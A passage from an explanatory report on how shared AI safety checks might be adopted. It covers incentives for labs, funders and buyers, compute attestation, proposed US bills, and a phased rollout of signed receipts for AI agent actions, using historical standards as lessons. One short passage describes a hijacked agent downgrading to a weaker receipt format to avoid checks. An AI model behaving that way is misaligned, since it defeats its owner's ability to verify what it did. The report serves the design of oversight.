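Anthropic's commitment was also unconditional, so it gave rivals no direct reason to follow. In the version of the example where everyone benefits, they would benefit without following. An unconditional step can still work if customers, employees or politicians reward the lab that takes it, because the others then lose something by not following. Anthropic could have offered further access on condition that named rivals matched it.

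The Accord got rivals to sign together, but it lacks most of what made World IPv6 Launch work. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules. The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements suggests that a company can count almost any outside review as compliance.

### Could journals, funders and buyers start it?

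Under two proposals from 2026, someone outside the labs would change what a lab gains by adopting shared checks. The first is a set of research rules in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. None of the ten safety papers in its pilot sample cited an independent check of the paper's main claim. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite one extends to 27.8%, but the practice is clearly not routine.

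The proposal would start with publication venues. A conference could reject any paper that makes a major safety claim without providing the materials to repeat the work and a report from people who tried to refute it. Every researcher who wanted to publish there would then have to do the same extra work. This should work for academics, but labs can publish on their own websites instead, as they do with system cards, so a conference has much less power over them than a browser has over a website.

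Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. This suits a check that benefits everyone, because the funder pays and no lab has to cover the cost for its rivals. A lottery would select some claims for checking, so a lab couldn't offer only its strongest ones. The teams would still need access to the models, which funding alone can't secure.

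The proposal puts regulators and government buyers third and predicts that they will be too slow to start adoption on their own. It also concedes that, under any of these routes, a lab that competes purely on capability would still be at a disadvantage if it went first.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rely more on buyers. They propose that independent bodies certify AI systems at several levels, based on how the systems perform in use. Buyers can't distinguish a careful company from one that merely sounds careful, so they have little reason to pay more for either. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

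Their precedent is SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company protects its customers' data. No law requires it, but business customers began to demand it from their suppliers, who then demanded it from their own suppliers. In the five-lab example, a lab that adopts alone loses 2, so a contract that required a certificate and was worth more than 2 would be enough to bring in the first lab, whether or not the check also helped its rivals.

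SOC 2 spread among thousands of suppliers that customers could replace, but only a few labs make the most capable models, so a buyer who insists on a certificate may have no other supplier. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who accept that many buyers care more about price, speed or brand, want investors, insurers and regulators to use the certificates as well. In June 2026, Connecticut created a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

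### Computing power and the bills before Congress

A lab gains least from going first with hardware attestation of its computing use. Chips in its data centres would sign records of how much computing they had done, so others could check a promise not to train a model beyond an agreed size. A lab that did this alone would reveal the scale of its work to competitors and learn nothing about theirs. The records also prove little unless they cover all the lab's chips, since it could move training to unrecorded ones. Even four labs would get limited reassurance if a fifth could train as much as it liked, so a pledge would probably have to include every major lab. A chipmaker such as Nvidia could make attestation easier to adopt by building the feature into every chip it sells.

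Legislation could cover every lab at once. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model.

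The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies could not make them leave as they can a nonprofit's staff. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the expected damages were large enough, this liability would work like the penalty in the five-lab example. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and labs outside American jurisdiction could still free-ride.

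## How should a launch be planned, and when should it wait?

A shared check that would benefit most parties can still fail at launch if they adopt it in the wrong order or an early fault scares them off. Thaler recommends a transition plan that covers what people already use, what each party would gain, the phases of the change, how to measure success, what to do if the change fails, and how to inform everyone involved.

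Signed receipts would let an agent's owner check what the agent did at each service. They are a good test case because, by Figuera's estimate, nobody had adopted them by 2026.

### What a plan for receipts would cover

Many services already keep logs, but they may record the same kind of event differently. An airline's log might show a refunded ticket as one cancelled sale, while a hotel's log might show a refunded booking as a completed sale and a separate refund. Software can often translate between two formats, but Thaler warns that it can almost never reconcile differences in meaning. The planners would therefore have to agree on what counts as a completed action before they design the receipt.

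The plan should explain the incentives of every party, including those that might lose. Thaler notes that wishful thinking can distort this analysis. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it, but few of these measures were valuable enough to bring about much adoption. Some early supporters also exaggerated the benefits of IPv6, which led sceptics to doubt the protocol. For receipts, the plan should say that services may not want to give customers evidence for a dispute.

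A plan can start each new phase on a fixed date or when adoption reaches a set level. The US set 12 June 2009 as the date for ending analogue television broadcasts, but it had a regulator to enforce the date. Nobody can impose a timetable on the whole internet, so Thaler finds adoption levels more useful there. Dates still seem to help, since most certificate authorities prepared for Chrome's first logging rule only in the last month before it took effect. A plan could use both by waiting until adoption reaches the required level and then announcing a date for the next phase.

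Planners can count the receipts in a public log, but they can't see how many are checked, because owners do that on their own computers. To measure checking, planners would need some owners to agree to share statistics. Services could also issue a few test receipts with deliberate errors and see how many owners respond.

The plan also needs a fallback. The websites that tried IPv6 for a day in 2011 had agreed to switch it off afterwards, which limited the damage if something went wrong. Some found no problems and left it on.

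Finally, many of the people who run these services never read standards documents, so the organisers have to reach them in other ways.

### Lessons from ideas that networks never adopted

*Path Aware Networking* (Dawkins, 2021) reviews attempts, most of which failed, to let computers learn about the route their data takes and adapt to it. The research group behind the review drew 13 lessons and judged that six would apply to any future proposal of this type. These six include rewarding early adopters, providing some benefit while adoption is partial, finding a way to pay for the work, and planning for failure. The lessons are informed judgements rather than measured effects, because they rest on engineers' own accounts of mostly unsuccessful projects, without a comparison group of successes.

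Several of these ideas lost to simpler alternatives. Integrated Services let an application such as video calling reserve network capacity, but it needed support from every router that might become a bottleneck. Between 1994 and 2000, internet providers upgraded their main links from 45 megabits to 2.4 gigabits per second, which left little reason to reserve capacity.

Quick-Start was meant to make data transfers start faster, but it needed the approval of every router along the path. Senders later got much of the same benefit by sending more data at the beginning, which required no change to the routers.

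Receipts also have a simpler alternative, which is to pass an agent's traffic through a relay that records every request. An owner can do this without help from any service. The record could show that the agent asked for a refund, but it wouldn't include the service's signed confirmation of what the service did. Planners should find out how many owners need that confirmation before asking 200 services to provide it.

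Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers warn senders about congestion before the routers have to discard data, shows how much a bad start can hurt adoption. Its designers had planned for gradual adoption, and the makers of major operating systems added it. But some home routers crashed when they received data marked for ECN, so several operating system makers shipped it switched off, and it often stayed off for decades.

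ECN recovered partly because servers began to accept it when another computer requested it, without requesting it themselves. Accepting it this way carried almost no risk. According to Thaler, the share of the million most popular web servers that supported ECN rose from near zero in 2008 to 11% in 2011 and 65% in late 2014. Few connections used it even then, because most computers still didn't request it. Receipts could start the same way, with owners' software ready to check them by default before many services issue any.

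Dawkins recommends that developers "deploy gently" by starting with a small group of users and watching for problems. Frequent software updates now make mistakes easier to correct than they were in the early 2000s, but they don't restore an adopter's confidence.

### A plan for 200 services

Suppose agents use 200 services, and the value of receipts depends on the share of agent traffic they cover. Suppose also that owners favour services that issue receipts, so the services share in the benefit. Without a reward like this, a service might never gain from issuing receipts, no matter how many others did.

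With the 27% tipping point from the earlier worked example, 54 of the 200 services must adopt if all carry equal traffic. If one service carries 30% of the traffic, its adoption alone is enough. It would get a benefit of 1.07 for a cost of 1, so it might need little persuasion. If it refused and the other 199 services shared the remaining traffic equally, 77 of them would have to adopt.

The organisers should therefore talk to the large service first, but the network would then depend on it. If receipts covered 40% of traffic and the large service stopped issuing them, coverage would fall to 10%, well below the tipping point.

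The table gives a possible plan, with illustrative percentages. The organisers move to the next phase only when they have met all three criteria.

| Phase | Issuing | Checking | Acting | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Five services issue receipts for 1% of their agent requests | Owners' software checks 90% of these receipts | Owners investigate nearly all test errors | Receipts delay or block ordinary requests |
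| Voluntary use | Receipts cover 40% of all agent traffic | Owners' software checks 70% of receipts | Owners investigate most test errors | Services issue many receipts that nobody reads |
| Default | Receipts cover 90% of traffic | Owners' software checks 90% of receipts | Most agents choose services with receipts where possible | Many owners turn this preference off |
| Enforcement | Receipts cover 99% of paid transactions | Payment companies check every receipt | They refuse payment without a valid receipt | Most refusals affect honest sales |

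A receipt does little good if nobody checks it, so the share of traffic with checked receipts should also pass the tipping point. In the second phase, receipts cover 40% of traffic and owners check 70% of them, so 28% of traffic has a checked receipt, which is just enough.

The IPv6 flow label is a field that lets a sender mark which pieces of data belong together, so that networks can handle them consistently. Few senders filled it in, and few networks used it. Senders had little reason to fill it in until networks used it, and networks couldn't rely on it because the standard let senders leave it at zero. Dawkins suggests that requiring senders to fill it in might have led to a different outcome. A similar rule could require each service that joins the receipt scheme to issue a receipt for every agent request. Owners could then treat a missing receipt from a participating service as suspicious,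 even while most other services issued none.

### Could an early standard lock in a bad design?

An early launch can make a poor design hard to replace. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gives the typewriter keyboard as an example. At the start of the 1880s, the US had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival layouts were appearing. But when touch typing arrived late in the decade, it was taught on QWERTY from the start. Typists then had reason to learn the layout most employers used, and employers had reason to buy machines most typists could use. Makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too, because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists couldn't easily relearn. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system".

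*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models how chance can decide such a contest. Suppose half of all services prefer receipt format A and half prefer format B. A service's preferred format is worth 10 more to it than the other, and each earlier adopter of a format adds 1 to that format's value. At first, every service chooses the format it prefers. Once A is ahead by 11 adopters, even services that prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. If services arrive in random order, one format gets a lead of 11 after 121 choices on average.

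The winning format may not be the better one in the long run. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse the result, and that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed the main example, the QWERTY keyboard. They reviewed typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout.

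Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that dependence on early choices often does no harm. Two formats may be equally good, or people may make the best choice they can and learn later that another would have been better. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they say the market has failed only if people could have known about a better option and had a feasible way to choose it. They add that the losses from a bad standard give people a reason to organise a switch. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that this classification was of limited use for studying history and misleading about policy.

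Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, suggest a middle position. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another, according to the encyclopedia entry *path dependence*. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges, which concludes that builders lacked perfect foresight but understood that early adoption would attract more adoption, and that some tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. AI companies could have the same motive to rush out a receipt format that suits their own products.

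A mistake in a standard is expensive to correct after many services have adopted it, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake and even though QWERTY is weak evidence that markets lock in bad standards. If changing the format costs each service 0.5, a correction costs 27 in total when 54 services have adopted and 100 when all 200 have. This favours piloting early and enforcing late, because services can learn from the pilot while few of them would have to change.

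A known flaw is a stronger reason to wait. In Figuera's design, for example, a log's operator can withhold receipts without the owner noticing. If payment companies made this format compulsory before anyone fixed the flaw, they would make the kind of avoidable mistake that even Liebowitz and Margolis would call a failure.

Version negotiation lets two programs agree on a format that both support, which makes a standard easier to correct later. It works only if programs use it regularly. The version number in HTTP changed so rarely that many programs ignored or misread it. The designers of HTTP/2 used a new method of negotiation and tested it with several draft versions before finishing the standard. Engineers also "grease" such features by making unused options appear to be in use, so that programs that can't handle a change fail early.

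Supporting two versions also lets a hijacked agent claim to understand only the older, weaker receipt format. The agent's owner could prevent this by stating the oldest acceptable version in the signed token that the agent shows to each service, but would then lose access to services that hadn't upgraded.

An expiry date for each version of a standard would limit how long that version stays in use, but only if somebody is willing to refuse it once the date arrives. The Internet Architecture Board once asked designers to include exit plans in their workarounds for networks whose computers share internet addresses, but the workarounds helped keep the old protocol, IPv4, in use and reduced the incentive to adopt its replacement, IPv6.

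### The padlock on phishing sites

A successful mark can mislead people who think it guarantees more than it does. Browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of an HTTPS site, which meant the connection was secure but not that the site's owner was honest. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that 49% of phishing sites showed a padlock in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier. In a 2017 survey by the security company PhishLabs, more than 80% of respondents thought the green padlock meant a site was legitimate, safe or both.

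The number of phishing sites with padlocks would have risen anyway as HTTPS spread, and neither figure measures how many people lost money because they trusted the symbol. But the misunderstanding lasted after Google redesigned the icon in 2016. In the company's 2021 research, only 11% of participants knew precisely what the padlock meant, according to the Chromium Blog. Google then decided to replace it with a more neutral settings icon, as iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reported.

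Some critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse dishonest sites. Aas and colleagues reply that an authority can't keep watching what a site publishes and can only penalize a whole domain. A news site could lose its certificate because of a harmful advertisement on one page. Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but stopped for these reasons.

A "verified receipt" badge could cause similar confusion. A fraudulent shop could issue an accurate receipt for a worthless product, and a buyer might take the badge as a recommendation. The designers could test the wording on ordinary users before launch, or show nothing for a valid receipt and warn only when one is missing.

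Warnings about missing receipts would appear almost everywhere at first, so people would soon ignore them. A visible badge is also one of the few rewards available to early adopters. One compromise is to retire the badge at a set point, such as when receipts cover half of all traffic. Another is to have the agent's software prefer services with receipts without showing people a badge, though those services would then have less to advertise.

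### Who gets to refuse?

Enforcement through one gatekeeper is quick, but it gives that gatekeeper power over everyone who has to comply. In the receipt plan, a dominant payment company could cut off a seller's income by rejecting its receipts. The company could also approve only its own log, or add conditions that have little to do with safety.

Fear of losing power can also slow adoption. Network operators worried that Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several networks, would let customers compare the networks' performance in real time. Dawkins thinks this could have been an obstacle to deployment. Some large services may object to receipts for the same reason, because receipts could let owners compare how often different services refuse requests or make errors.

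Relying heavily on one organisation can be a problem even if it has good intentions. In 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued more than half of the web's valid certificates. Its board includes people from public-interest groups, universities and major funders, and it publishes the number of requests it gets from law enforcement. But as an American organisation it must follow US sanctions, so it refuses service to some people and limits service to some governments.

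Requiring several operators reduces dependence on any one of them. Chrome already requires certificate timestamps from at least two log operators, and a receipt standard could do the same. This adds cost, and two operators may still use the same cloud provider or be subject to the same government. The requirement also doesn't limit the power of the company that decides which operators count.

Open governance could help with that decision. A body that includes services, agent developers and owners could set the approval criteria and hear appeals, but it may have little power over how a gatekeeper uses the standard. For example, Certificate Transparency is an open standard, yet Google and Apple each decide which logs their own browsers accept.

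Competition between payment companies would let a wrongly rejected seller try another company, but it would also let a seller that didn't want to issue receipts choose the company with the weakest rules.
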